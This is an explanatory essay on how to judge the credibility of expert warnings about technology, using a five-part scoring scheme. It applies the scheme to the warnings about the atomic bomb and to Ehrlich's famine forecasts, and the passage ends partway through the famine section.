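# How credible are expert warnings about transformative technology? Dated forecasts and structural arguments compared

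## What an expert warning claims, and how each part can be checked

An expert warning is a public claim, by someone with relevant expertise, that a technology will or may cause serious harm unless people act. Physicists warned about the atomic bomb, biologists about recombinant DNA (genetic material from different organisms joined in a laboratory) and chemists about chlorofluorocarbons, the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Computer scientists now warn about artificial intelligence (AI). Governments have to decide whether to act on a warning before the harm appears, and most of the people who decide cannot check the science themselves.

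Most warnings contain several claims, and some can turn out true while others turn out false. People tend to remember a warning as right or wrong as a whole, which makes the record of earlier warnings harder to use in judging new ones.

Take an invented case. A virologist writes in a newspaper that within ten years a small laboratory will be able to build a dangerous virus from DNA that it buys by post. No law obliges the sellers to check what they ship or to whom, and checking costs them money and customers, so sooner or later someone with bad intentions will order the parts, build the virus and release it. More than a million people will die. The virologist asks for a law that makes every seller screen every order. The article makes five claims:

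- A capability: small laboratories will be able to build such a virus.
- A date: they will be able to do it within ten years.
- A mechanism, meaning the causal route to the harm: sellers who gain nothing by checking will supply someone who means to do damage.
- A consequence, meaning the harm itself, whatever route leads to it: a man-made virus kills more than a million people.
- A remedy: a screening law would make this much less likely.

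The epidemic might come from an accident at a government laboratory that never bought DNA by post. The virologist would then have predicted the harm but not how it would happen, and the screening law would not have prevented it. Or small laboratories might gain the ability in four years, well before the deadline, without anyone misusing it.

### Forecasts and structural arguments

The capability and the date together make a forecast, which is a claim that a stated event will happen by a stated date, with or without a probability. This one is a capability forecast because it concerns what a technology will be able to do. The reasoning about the sellers is a structural argument, which gives lasting features of a situation (who controls what, who gains, who can stop) as reasons to expect an outcome, but doesn't give a date.

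The blog Understanding Society (2009) includes both a dated forecast and a structural claim among its examples of predictions about society. The forecast is that Germany will lead the world in solar energy research by 2020, which can be checked by comparing countries' research in that year. The structural claim is that the Chinese government will act strategically to prevent independent regional labour organisations from emerging. It has no date, but it would be wrong if such organisations grew and the government knew about them and left them alone. The blog also distinguishes between the kinds of reasoning behind predictions. Some people extend a current trend, which is how many dated forecasts are made. Others reason from hypotheses about social mechanisms or from what a strategic actor is likely to do, as structural arguments usually do.

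A forecast without a probability is wrong if the date passes and the event has not happened. If the forecaster gave a probability, one miss is weaker evidence, because an event with a 70% chance fails to happen three times in ten. Only a track record, the scored results of many forecasts, shows whether the forecaster's percentages are reliable. A structural argument is weaker if the features it relies on are absent, for instance because the sellers already screen orders to protect their reputations. It is also weaker if the features are present for decades in many countries without the outcome following, or if the outcome is just as common where the features are missing, which suggests that something else causes it.

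The demand that a claim should run some risk of failing comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he held that scientific theories entail predictions that later observations might show to be false, and that scientists revise or reject a theory when its predictions fail. He also separated two senses of "prediction". The Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy* words the scientific sense as "if you want A, do B", which anyone can test by doing B and seeing whether A happens, and the other sense as "A will happen". Popper called the second sense historical prophecy and condemned it in Marx, among others.

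On this view, the remedy is the most scientific part of the virologist's article, since a country can pass the law and compare its results with its neighbours'. The mechanism also qualifies if it is restated as a conditional prediction, such as "if sellers do not screen orders, dangerous ones will get through". A researcher could test that by placing harmless trial orders. The bare statement that a man-made epidemic is coming is prophecy. Popper's test seems too strict for dated forecasts, though. "A will happen by 2035" states no condition, but anyone who waits can see it fail, so it meets his own demand that a claim risk being proved wrong. A claim therefore deserves distrust when it has neither a condition nor a date. Even so, the failure of a dated forecast gives little idea of what went wrong.

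The economist Friedrich Hayek, who had close ties with Popper, explained why a sound theory may still yield no date. In his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974), he argued that putting numbers into a formula should be easy once someone has them, but that ascertaining "the particular facts" is difficult and sometimes impossible. Economists are therefore increasingly confined to "mere pattern predictions" (quoted in socialscience.international, *Friedrich Hayek's The Pretence of Knowledge*). For example, an economist who hears that a city has capped rents far below the market level can predict a shortage of flats, but not which families will go without or in which month the waiting list will close, because those outcomes depend on thousands of facts that nobody has collected.

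The virologist's structural argument is also a pattern prediction. The year of the first misuse depends on chance details, such as whether a resentful person has laboratory training and whether a seller is careless, so an expert can understand the pattern well without any special insight into the year. But a pattern prediction can be tested only if it rules out some outcomes, and many warnings leave the reader to work out which ones.

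### Four types of prediction, and a test against history

A finer sorting comes from Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. They count every falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction and divide such statements into four types:

- Timelines and outcome predictions give dates for milestones. An example is the claim that a machine will pass the Turing test, a test of humanlike conversation, by 2000.
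- Scenarios are conditional. If someone builds a human-level AI that is cheap to run and easy to copy, mass unemployment will follow.
- Plans are conditional on somebody carrying out a set of steps, such as scanning a human brain and simulating the scan on a computer in order to create an AI.
- Issues and metastatements cover problems with an approach and claims about the field as a whole, among them Steve Omohundro's argument that AI systems of most designs would behave in certain potentially dangerous ways.

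The four types match the five parts of a warning fairly well. The capability and date form a timeline prediction, and the remedy is a plan. The mechanism and consequence form a scenario, or a metastatement if the warner claims that nearly every version of the technology will lead to the same trouble. A single article may contain all four types, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

Armstrong and colleagues also propose a test for models that extend a pattern without explaining its cause. They ask whether the model would still have been true if world history had gone slightly differently. They try this on a model by Robin Hanson, in which humanity has passed through a series of revolutions (in brain size, hunting, agriculture and industry) whose timing predicts the date and speed of the next. Small changes in history could have altered that timing. Climate or geography could have confined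 early humans to a few regions and shifted the dates of hunting and farming. The ancient Greeks could have started a slow industrial revolution, or Europe could have lacked large coal reserves and industrialised late. If those dates could easily have been different, the pattern in them is a weak guide to the next revolution. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip, does much better, because it is hard to think of a small change that would break the trend without also ending technological civilisation. The best candidate is the loss of free markets, an assumption that the law's users seldom mention.

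The test is still useful for structural arguments, although its authors did not design it for them and say that philosophical arguments have no exact equivalent of it. If a different company had led the trade in DNA, or the chemistry had arrived fifteen years later, the virologist's date would be wrong but the argument about sellers would stand. If governments had licensed buyers from the start, as many do with explosives, the argument would fail, which shows that it depends on the absence of licences. An argument has some claim to be structural if it still holds when the inventor, company and decade are changed, but not if it needs a particular firm to win a particular contract.

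Forecast dates deserve more trust in some fields than in others, and Armstrong and colleagues explain part of the difference by separating "grind" from "insight". Grind is hard work and money applied to a problem people already know how to solve. Experienced managers can often estimate how long it will take, at least for projects they are not running themselves. Insight means somebody has to have an unexpected idea. Mathematicians have worked on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture, since the nineteenth century without a good method for forecasting when someone will prove it. The virologist's ten years may be a decent estimate if a small laboratory lacks only cheaper DNA, but it is close to a guess if the laboratory lacks an idea.

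Expertise does not cover all five parts equally either. The same paper reproduces a table by the psychologist James Shanteau, in which experts judge well on repetitive tasks with feedback, where the decision is about things, and badly on unique tasks without feedback, where it is about behaviour. A virologist gets feedback from laboratory work every week, and so has earned some trust on what laboratories can do. How sellers respond to costs is a question about behaviour, on which an economist may know more. Whether a screening law would work depends on police, customs officers and foreign governments, and the virologist may have no expertise in how they act.

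### Why a warning can be right about the harm and wrong about the rest

Suppose that the virologist's date, mechanism and consequence each have a probability of 0.6 of holding, and that none of them affects the others. The probability that all three hold is

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216,

or about 0.22. The consequence alone, a man-made epidemic by any route and at any date, keeps its probability of 0.6. So the epidemic happens with the date, the mechanism or both wrong in 0.6 − 0.216 = 0.384 of the possible futures, and happens as described in 0.216 of them. In this example, even if the harm occurs, the odds are nearly two to one that the virologist was mistaken about how or when.

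Real claims affect one another. For example, a market full of careless sellers makes an epidemic more likely, which raises the probability of the full story. If each claim still has a probability of 0.6 but we don't know how the claims are connected, the probability of the full story could be anywhere from 0 (if the claims are never all true together) to 0.6 (if they are always either all true or all false). However they are connected, the harm happening by any route and at any date is at least as likely as the full story, because the full story includes the harm.

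Experts who are overconfident about each claim in a warning can be even more overconfident about the warning as a whole. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from political experts for his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. In a Knowledge at Wharton interview, *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, he said that events to which experts gave a 90% chance happened about 70% of the time. An expert who is 90% sure of each of three independent claims would put the chance that all three are true at 73%. If such claims are true only 70% of the time, that chance is 34%.

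Each added detail makes a story less probable but easier to picture, so readers can easily mistake a detailed story for a likelier one. Tetlock tested this with exercises in which experts imagined different ways that events might unfold. In a chapter-by-chapter review of Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*, LeCompte reports that imagining a scenario made it seem likelier, and that this effect was stronger for experts than for well-informed amateurs and grew with more detail. Participants sometimes gave a set of alternatives probabilities that added up to well over 100%. Names, months and a plot may therefore make a warning more persuasive but less likely to come true as written.

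This does not justify falling back on the vaguest version of a warning. "Some new technology will one day do great damage" is almost certainly true, but it gives a government no useful information. Armstrong and colleagues similarly argue that when a critic exposes a prediction's hidden assumptions, the prediction usually becomes weaker but more likely to be true. A warner who was right only about the harm deserves credit in proportion to how surprising that harm was to informed people when the warning appeared.

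### When a late warning still earns credit

If the harm is judged separately from the date, a forecaster who missed the date can always say that the event is still coming. Tetlock often heard this defence. His project ran for almost 20 years and collected about 28,000 predictions, according to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, and many of the experts whose forecasts failed would not concede that their thinking was at fault. LeCompte lists seven defences they used, including that the forecast was right but "off on timing", that a freak event had intervened, that the forecast had nearly come true, and that the forecaster had been unlucky. Some experts said that theirs had been the right mistake to make given the stakes, a defence that comes naturally to people who issue warnings.

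Any of these may be true on a given occasion, but experts used them selectively, which is a reason to doubt them. Collins notes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that experts claimed near misses for themselves and almost never granted them to rivals. Tetlock also found that hedgehogs, his name for experts who explain most things by one big idea, forecast less accurately than foxes, who draw on many ideas and criticise their own. He tried giving partial credit for near misses, but LeCompte reports that only implausibly generous credit closed the gap.

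A worked example shows how much a missed date should lower a reader's confidence in a warning. Suppose the virologist gave a 70% chance that a small laboratory would build such a virus within ten years. A government scientist, who thought the work far too difficult and trusted the sellers to police themselves, gave 10%. A reader initially finds the two accounts equally credible. Ten years pass and no laboratory has built the virus. The virologist had given that outcome a probability of 0.3, and the government scientist 0.9. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, the odds move from 1:1 to 0.3:0.9, or 1:3, so the reader's credence in the virologist's account should fall from 50% to 25%.

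Tetlock measured how far his experts changed their views in such situations. After a failed forecast, according to LeCompte, foxes shifted their views by 59% of the amount that Bayes' theorem prescribed and hedgehogs by 19%. In the example, a fox would end near 35% after ten uneventful years and a hedgehog near 45%. Hedgehogs did update when the evidence favored them, moving by 80% of the prescribed amount after a successful forecast.

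Suppose next that in the tenth year the police find someone who has collected half the parts of a virus from sellers who asked no questions. If the virologist's account made such a discovery four times as likely as the rival account did, the odds go from 1:3 to 4:3, and the reader's credence rises to 57%, higher than at the start despite the missed date. If the government scientist had expected careless sales just as firmly, the discovery would favour neither side and the reader's credence would stay at 25%. If the virologist had written only that this would happen "one day", ten quiet years would not have lowered the reader's credence, and nor would fifty more. But because nothing could have counted against that account, its survival would be no reason to believe it.

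A warning that missed its date therefore earns credit only if it meets three conditions. The mechanism must be at work, with early steps that an outsider can observe. The warner must have stated beforehand a date, quantity or event after which the argument would count as wrong. Rival accounts from the same period must have predicted something else. The warning then earns credit for the mechanism, and for the consequence if the harm has arrived, but its date still counts as wrong.

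This rule is strict and will sometimes be unfair. Few people who write to a newspaper in alarm say what would make them withdraw the warning, so someone who was right about a slow harm may get less credit than she deserves. A looser rule would accept "not yet" from everyone, including people whose predicted harm will never happen.

### The five-part score

Each case below gets a separate mark for each of the warning's five parts. The mark is "right", "partly right", "wrong" or "open", where "open" covers both claims that cannot be tested yet and claims that the evidence cannot settle. There is no total score, because a good forecast of a capability cannot make up for a remedy that would have failed.

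| Part | Evidence that it was right | Evidence that it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The technology came to do what the warner described | It stopped short, or did something different |
| Date | The event that the warner dated happened by then | The date passed first |
| Mechanism | The harm, or its early stages, came by the route described | The harm came by another route, or the conditions held for a long time and nothing followed |
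| Consequence | Harm of the stated kind and size occurred, by any route | The danger had a fair chance to appear, nobody took precautions, and the harm did not occur |
| Remedy | People adopted it and the harm shrank, more than it did where people had not | People adopted it and the harm came anyway, or it stayed away equally where they had not |

The marks apply to the warning as its author first published it. Armstrong and colleagues insist on this because people misremember their own failed predictions as successes. They apply this rule to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an early critic of AI who later said that he had never called achievements in AI impossible. They set that later statement aside because his 1965 paper strongly suggests that he thought progress was near its limit.

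Consequence and remedy are the hardest parts to mark, because a warning can change the events it describes. Popper observed that a social scientist's pronouncements affect the society they describe and can become false as a result. If the virologist's law passes and no epidemic comes, either the law prevented one (an averted harm) or none would have happened even without precautions (a false alarm). The record shows no epidemic in either case, so telling them apart requires a comparison with a country that passed no such law or with the years before it took effect. Where no comparison exists, the mark for the consequence is "open".

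## The atomic bomb: warnings of an arms race and of nuclear war

The physicists who warned about the atomic bomb wrote before any bomb had exploded, and most of them were helping to build one. They gave estimates with dates, and they argued that rivalry between states would lead to an arms race that would probably end in war. Eighty years of history are enough to test the estimates and the claim about the arms race fairly, but the claim about war is much harder to settle.

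### What the physicists claimed, 1933 to 1945

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard (1968) recalled in *Reminiscences* that he saw how a nuclear chain reaction might work while crossing a London street in September 1933. According to the BBC's *A Point of View*, he told this story twice with slightly different details. He reasoned that if an element gave off two neutrons (uncharged particles from the nucleus) whenever it absorbed one, a large enough mass of it would keep the reaction going. He had read H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*, in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities in 1956, so when he applied for a patent in 1934 he assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. But he knew of no element that gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed. His first candidate, beryllium, cannot sustain a chain reaction, and the physicists he approached showed no enthusiasm.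 Chemists in Berlin discovered fission, the splitting of the uranium nucleus, only at the end of 1938. Szilard had correctly guessed that a chain reaction was possible, but he gave no date, and his idea was not yet a warning because he kept it from the public.

In March 1940 Frisch and Peierls, two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, sent the British government a technical description of an atomic bomb. In the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* (1940), they calculated that the bomb would release as much energy as 1,000 tons of dynamite. They estimated that the critical size, the smallest amount of uranium-235 that would explode, was about a pound (0.45 kilograms), and said that this was their only uncertain figure. According to *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024), the estimate was far too low, although the analysis behind it was sound. The Hiroshima bomb contained about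 64 kilograms of enriched uranium.

Frisch and Peierls thought it "quite conceivable" that Germany was already developing the weapon. They argued that no shelter would protect a population against it and that the most effective reply would be "a counter-threat with a similar bomb", so Britain should start production at once even if it never meant to use the bomb to attack. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* (2025), the memorandum set off the British programme, which later merged with the American one. Germany never built a bomb, a possibility the two physicists had allowed for when they wrote that perhaps nobody in Germany had yet had the idea. But acting on their warning helped to create the weapon that later warnings were about.

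The Danish physicist Niels Bohr joined the Allied project after escaping from occupied Denmark in 1943. In July 1944 he wrote to President Roosevelt, in a memorandum later published in his *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950), that without an agreement on control "any temporary advantage, however great, may be outweighed by a perpetual menace". He argued that states could prevent a secret competition only by opening their laboratories, industries and military preparations to one another, and that they would do so only in return for a guarantee of common security. Bohr wanted the Allies to raise the matter with one another early. In a second memorandum, in March 1945, he explained that an approach made after rival preparations were far advanced might look like coercion.

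Bohr gave no date for the arms race, but he expected that simpler methods of production would come "probably within the very near future" and put the bomb within reach of any nation with great industrial resources. A colleague, writing in The New York Review of Books, thought Bohr had expected bomb-making to become easier than it did.

Neither Churchill nor Roosevelt took Bohr's advice. According to *The thinkability of nuclear weapons*, Churchill lectured Bohr and his son "like schoolboys" in May 1944, while Roosevelt seemed taken with Bohr's ideas when he met the two men that August. Three weeks later, Roosevelt and Churchill rejected the suggestion that they tell the world about the project with a view to international control, and ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities (*The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, Roosevelt and Churchill, 1944).

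The fullest warning came on 11 June 1945, five weeks before the first test. Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report*, were seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, Szilard among them, and they addressed the American government. They considered four ways in which the United States might protect itself without an international agreement, and rejected the first three:

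- Secrecy would fail because the basic facts were common knowledge. Soviet scientists had understood them in 1940 and could retrace the American steps "within a few years". In peacetime the project's own scientists would scatter to universities and continue related work.
- Buying up the uranium would fail because the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the earth's land. The chance that it had no large deposits was too small to rely on.
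- A larger stockpile would not deter an attack. A rival who feared being outgunned might strike first, perhaps with bombs hidden in American cities beforehand, and the United States would struggle to retaliate by aircraft against a country whose people and factories were spread over a huge area.
- Dispersing the cities and industries might work, but only through a radical change in American society.

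The Franck Report concluded that without "effective international control", a nuclear arms race was "certain to ensue" once the world learned of the bomb, and that war was the likely result. Other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight or ten to draw level if the United States kept working hard. The report asked the government to demonstrate the bomb to the world in an uninhabited place instead of dropping it on Japan without warning. It also asked the government to seek an agreement with real inspections, for example by rationing uranium ore or tracking every pound mined.

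Anyone who scores this warning needs the June 1945 text, because military censors changed the version that the public read in 1946. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2012) documents the changes in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*. The censors deleted political passages, including the final plea for international control. They also changed the scientists' statement that the new weapon was a million times more destructive than the rocket bomb, replacing "million" with "thousand".

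### How long the American monopoly lasted

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and three weeks after Hiroshima, which was almost exactly the upper end of the Franck committee's first estimate. Nearly everyone else expected the Soviet bomb later, including General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project. The historian Michael Gordin collected the other forecasts in this table in his book *How Long Until Armageddon?*.

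| Made in | Made by | Estimate | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1945 | Franck and colleagues | 3 to 4 years | 1948–49 |
| September 1945 | Groves, to the War Department | up to 10 years | by 1955 |
| October 1945 | Szilard, to Congress | 6 years | 1951 |
| November 1945 | Groves, to the Senate | 15 to 20 years, if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy | 1960–65 |
| December 1945 | Senator Arthur Vandenberg | perhaps 2 years | 1947 |
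| 1946 | The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz | 5 years | 1951 |
| September 1948 | CIA | mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 | 1950–53 |

Gordin found that people with more access to secrets tended to give longer and less accurate estimates. Groves knew, as most others did not, that the Americans and their partners controlled 97% of the world's known uranium. He also had a low opinion of Soviet engineers and thought a ruined economy could not build a whole new industry. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, President Truman thought the Soviets would "never" match the American achievement.

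Groves was more accurate about the obstacles to a Soviet bomb than about its date. According to Gordin, the shortage of uranium and the state of heavy industry slowed the Soviet project most. But Stalin could force an entire economy to serve the project regardless of the harm to civilians, and nobody had allowed for that. The forecasters also left out espionage. In a study of the wartime bomb programmes, the philosopher Toby Ord (2022) describes Soviet spying on the American and British work as a dramatic success. The physicists' dates were better partly by luck, because they had concentrated on the science, which state terror could not speed up.

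The forecasters also seldom defined what they were forecasting. "Five years" could mean the time to a working reactor, a first test or a stockpile. People who gave that figure in 1945 were still giving it in 1949. Franck and colleagues were no more exact, since "overcome our present head start" might mean more than a first test.

The structural argument depends much less on such details. If the Soviet Union had had no spies and a milder ruler, its first bomb would probably have come some years later, but the monopoly would still have ended. Britain tested a bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. The argument therefore holds across decades and countries, while the estimate of three or four years does not. The ore monopoly did not preserve the bomb monopoly either, because uranium proved fairly plentiful once governments looked for it.

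### The physicists who dismissed atomic energy

Before Groves, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, had also underestimated how soon others would harness atomic energy. In a remark that set Szilard thinking, he told a meeting in September 1933 that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine".

A physics blog post, *Advent calendar #23* (2011), defends Rutherford on the grounds that he was discussing reactions set off by a proton beam, which really is a hopeless way to produce energy. But according to a biography that Szilard's editors quote in a footnote, he added that commercial control of atomic energy was not likely "ever" to come, which is a broader claim than one about proton beams. The historian John Jenkin thinks instead that Rutherford saw the weapon coming and deliberately played the idea down to delay it.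 If so, the remark is poor evidence of how well he could forecast, though it is still a reason for caution about what experts say in public.

Ord, in *The Precipice*, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, both use Rutherford's remark to argue that it is unsafe to rely on confident dismissals. Ord grants that an eminent scientist's doubts are a reason to be sceptical of a technology, "but not to bet our lives against it". Both also cite the physicist Enrico Fermi and the aviator Wilbur Wright. Fermi told Szilard in 1939 that a chain reaction was a "remote possibility", and within four years he was running the first reactor. Wright said in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, but he flew in 1903.

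A reply to both men, *Failures in technology forecasting?*, accepts their broad conclusion but disputes the evidence. Rutherford's remark annoyed Szilard into looking for a way round it, so the prediction helped bring about its own failure. Fermi said that by "remote" he meant a ten per cent chance, and events with that probability do sometimes happen. The only source for Wright's forecast is his own 1908 speech, given when the story made his success look more remarkable. The most serious problem is that the cases were not chosen at random. A writer looking for bad forecasts could find four almost as easily if experts were right 99% of the time as if they were right 1% of the time.

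One reader of the essay replied that when dismissing a discovery provokes someone to make it, technology looks less predictable rather than more. Another noted that few people would take "remote possibility" to mean ten per cent, so an expert can hold a sensible estimate and still mislead most listeners. The physicist Isidor Rabi told Fermi at the time that ten per cent was not remote if it meant that they might die of it.

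The objection about sampling seems right, because four chosen cases cannot show how often experts wrongly dismiss a technology. A claim about experts' usual accuracy needs a sample chosen without knowing the results. Ord's advice needs much less evidence, because if the harm is very large, a few clear failures are enough to show that a confident dismissal should not end the discussion. Of the dismissals by Rutherford, Fermi and Wright, Rutherford's is the clearest failure, unless Jenkin is right. Fermi's is mainly a failure of communication, and Wright's is too poorly documented to be strong evidence.

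### Two warnings that came too early

People who warned about the bomb in the 1960s made the opposite mistake. C. P. Snow, an English novelist and former physicist, told the American Association for the Advancement of Science in December 1960 that unless states accepted some restriction of nuclear arms, beginning with a ban on tests, China and several other states would have bombs within six years, and "within, at the most, ten years, some of those bombs are going off". He called this "not a risk but a certainty". He argued that it did not matter whether the cause was accident, folly or madness, because with enough bombs in enough hands an explosion was a statistical fact.

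China tested a bomb in 1964, well within Snow's six years, and the American and Soviet stockpiles together nearly doubled during the decade. Although the situation he feared mostly came about, no bomb went off in war or by accident by the end of 1970, nor has one since. His defenders could say that his condition no longer held after 1963, when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop all tests except those underground, but that treaty did not limit the number of bombs.

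Snow's forecast failed, and his certainty makes the failure worse. For even 95% confidence in an explosion within ten years to be justified, the risk would have had to be about 26% a year. At that rate, the chance of getting from 1960 to 2026 without an explosion would be a few in a billion. Snow may have been right that a risk exists, but it must have been far smaller than he claimed.

President Kennedy was more careful, because he attached a condition to his forecast. At a press conference in March 1963 he said he was "haunted by the feeling" that, unless the test-ban talks succeeded, there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and fifteen or twenty by 1975. He could imagine a president in the 1970s facing a world in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations" had the weapons. By the end of 1975 six countries had tested a nuclear device, and a seventh, Israel, had probably built bombs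 without an open test. There are nine nuclear states today. Kennedy's numbers were much too high, but they assumed that the talks would fail, and his government and its successors worked hard to prevent that. His forecast may therefore describe a harm that people averted.

### Why there has been no nuclear war

Franck and colleagues made two separate structural claims, that the American monopoly would give way to an arms race and that the race was likely to end in war. The race did happen, and by the mid-1980s the United States and the Soviet Union had more than 60,000 warheads between them. But no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Three explanations for this have different consequences for the argument.

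In 1940 Frisch and Peierls put forward the idea of deterrence, that nobody attacks a country that can strike back with the same weapon. If deterrence explains the peace, the second claim was wrong. Those who made it had considered deterrence but thought that a surprise attack could cripple the victim's reply, which was plausible when aircraft carried the bombs. From 1960 the United States kept nuclear missiles on submarines that an enemy could not find, and the Soviet Union later did the same. The temptation to strike first depended on retaliation being difficult, so the argument would still apply to a new nuclear state that keeps its few bombs at one or two known sites. Deterrence also does not explain why the United States dropped no more bombs after Nagasaki, even though it had no nuclear reply to fear until 1949.

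If treaties prevented the disaster that Franck and colleagues predicted, their argument could still be right, because they predicted it only if states failed to agree. But the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, probably the most dangerous moment of the period, came before the first important nuclear treaty, so treaties are a poor explanation for why it did not lead to nuclear war. They better explain why few states have nuclear weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined it, and North Korea announced its withdrawal three years before its first test. This pattern suggests that membership makes a difference, but it may also be that the countries that least wanted a bomb were the most willing to sign, and American promises to defend allies such as West Germany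 and Japan gave many of them less reason to want one.

If the world has so far avoided nuclear war by luck, the scientists were right about the danger. Their structural argument would then be sound, and this case would lend some support to models that apply similar reasoning to races between AI developers. The evidence for luck is mainly a record of near misses.

### Judging a risk from near misses

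In January 1961, four weeks after Snow's speech, an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government engineer who later reviewed the accident concluded that one simple switch had prevented an explosion. In November 1979, a training program made American warning screens show a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked the radars and satellites and found nothing. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm.

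The quiet years on their own say little about small risks. Suppose that the chance of nuclear war has been the same, *p*, in each of the 77 years since the Soviet test. The chance of no war in all that time is (1 − *p*)⁷⁷, which gives:

- 2% if the risk is 5% a year
- 46% if the risk is 1% a year
- 93% if the risk is 0.1% a year.

The record is therefore strong evidence against a risk of 5% a year. It is only twice as likely under a risk of 0.1% a year as under 1%, even though a 1% risk would have made a war by now slightly more likely than not.

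The risk from near misses is how often they happen multiplied by the chance that each one ends in war, and a list of incidents gives only the frequency. Suppose there have been ten serious near misses. If each had an even chance of ending in war, the chance of avoiding war in all ten was about one in a thousand, so we can rule out odds that high. The chance of avoiding war was 35% if each had a one in ten chance of causing it, and 90% if each had a one in a hundred chance. A long list of near misses could therefore reflect either great luck or working safeguards.

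Historians can better judge how close each incident came to disaster by asking what else could have prevented it. In 1979 several independent sensors contradicted the screens, so the alarm had little chance of escalating. The accident in North Carolina came much closer to disaster if the engineer was right about the switch. Petrov's case lies somewhere between them, because his superiors and the Soviet leadership would still have had to decide how to respond to his report, and nobody knows what they would have done.

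The record is also biased, because an all-out nuclear war might leave few historians, so the people who study near misses will mostly live in worlds where they ended well. The long peace is therefore weaker evidence that all-out war is unlikely. The bias does not weaken the evidence against Snow's forecast, because plenty of people would have survived the explosion of a single bomb and written about it.

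### Scoring the scientists' warning

The marks apply to Bohr's memoranda and the Franck Report together. Bohr made the argument for openness, and all the dates come from the Franck Report.

| Part | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Right | Other industrial states learned to build bombs that could destroy cities |
| Date | Partly right | The first Soviet bomb came after four years, but the Soviet stockpile did not draw even within ten |
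| Mechanism | Partly right | Secrecy and control of uranium failed and a race followed, but the race has not led to war |
| Consequence | Open | No nuclear war has followed, and deterrence, treaties and luck could each explain it |
| Remedy | Open | Governments never tried the full system of international control |

The grade for the forecast's date is based on the estimate of eight or ten years. In 1955 the American stockpile was still more than ten times the size of the Soviet one, and the Soviet Union did not catch up in numbers until the late 1970s.

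International control came closest to being tried in March 1946, when Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) gave the State Department a plan for an international authority in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*. In June 1950 Bohr wrote that the United Nations negotiations had failed. Their failure shows that the American and Soviet governments would not agree on terms for inspections, but not whether inspections would have prevented the arms race. Bohr had feared such a failure in 1945, when he advised the Allies to offer international control before the bomb was ready.

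## Famine and resource exhaustion: forecasts drawn from growth models

In the late 1960s and early 1970s, biologists and computer modellers warned that the growth of population and industry would outrun the world's food, minerals and capacity to absorb pollution. Their warning was much broader than that of the physicists of 1945, which concerned one weapon. Some of them gave dates for the disaster, which are easy to check. Half a century of growth has also tested their structural argument that growth on a finite planet must come to a painful stop.

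### The famines that Ehrlich predicted

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the Stanford University biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote, "The battle to feed all of humanity is over." He predicted that in the 1970s "hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death" whatever crash programmes governments began, and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world death rate. He expected massive famines by the early 1980s at the latest. According to Smithsonian Magazine, his peers knew him for studies of how butterflies and flowering plants evolve together, which gave him no special knowledge of farming or trade.

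Ehrlich based his forecast on population doubling times. The world's population was doubling about every 37 years, and many poor countries were doubling theirs in 20 to 35. A country that doubles its population in 25 years must also double its food, roads and doctors in that time just to maintain its standard of living. Growth had to end eventually, either because people had fewer children or because war, famine and disease killed more of them. Ehrlich thought it was too late for lower birth rates to prevent large famines. He quoted one expert who did not see how India could feed another 200 million people by 1980, and another who thought India's grain harvest of 93 to 95 million tons had reached its maximum.

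India's population grew roughly as expected, but new varieties of wheat and rice soon lifted the harvest well above that maximum. Worldwide, famines killed about 130 million people between 1870 and 1970 and fewer than 9 million between 1970 and 2022, according to the World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality*. "Hundreds of millions" means at least 200 million, which is more than twenty times the later figure, even though that figure covers five decades and the forecast covered one. Our World in Data's *Famines and the deaths in them* (2025) explains that these figures leave out famines that killed fewer than 100,000 people, but about 1,900 famines just below that threshold would have had to go uncounted to make up the difference.

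The figures also leave out deaths from everyday malnutrition, which matters for judging the book's revised edition of 1971. In that edition, Ehrlich moved the predicted deaths of hundreds of millions to "the 1970s and 1980s" and raised his estimate of current starvation deaths from at least 3.5 million a year to at least 10 million. Ten million a year for twenty years is 200 million, so the revised forecast could come true without any new famine if enough deaths counted as starvation. The forecast about the death rate avoids this problem because it covers deaths from every cause. The world death rate fell in both decades.

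Ehrlich's forecast of famine in the 1970s was unconditional, unlike President Kennedy's forecast about the spread of nuclear weapons. Ehrlich said that people would starve "in spite of any crash programs", which rules out the defence that better crops and family planning averted the famines.

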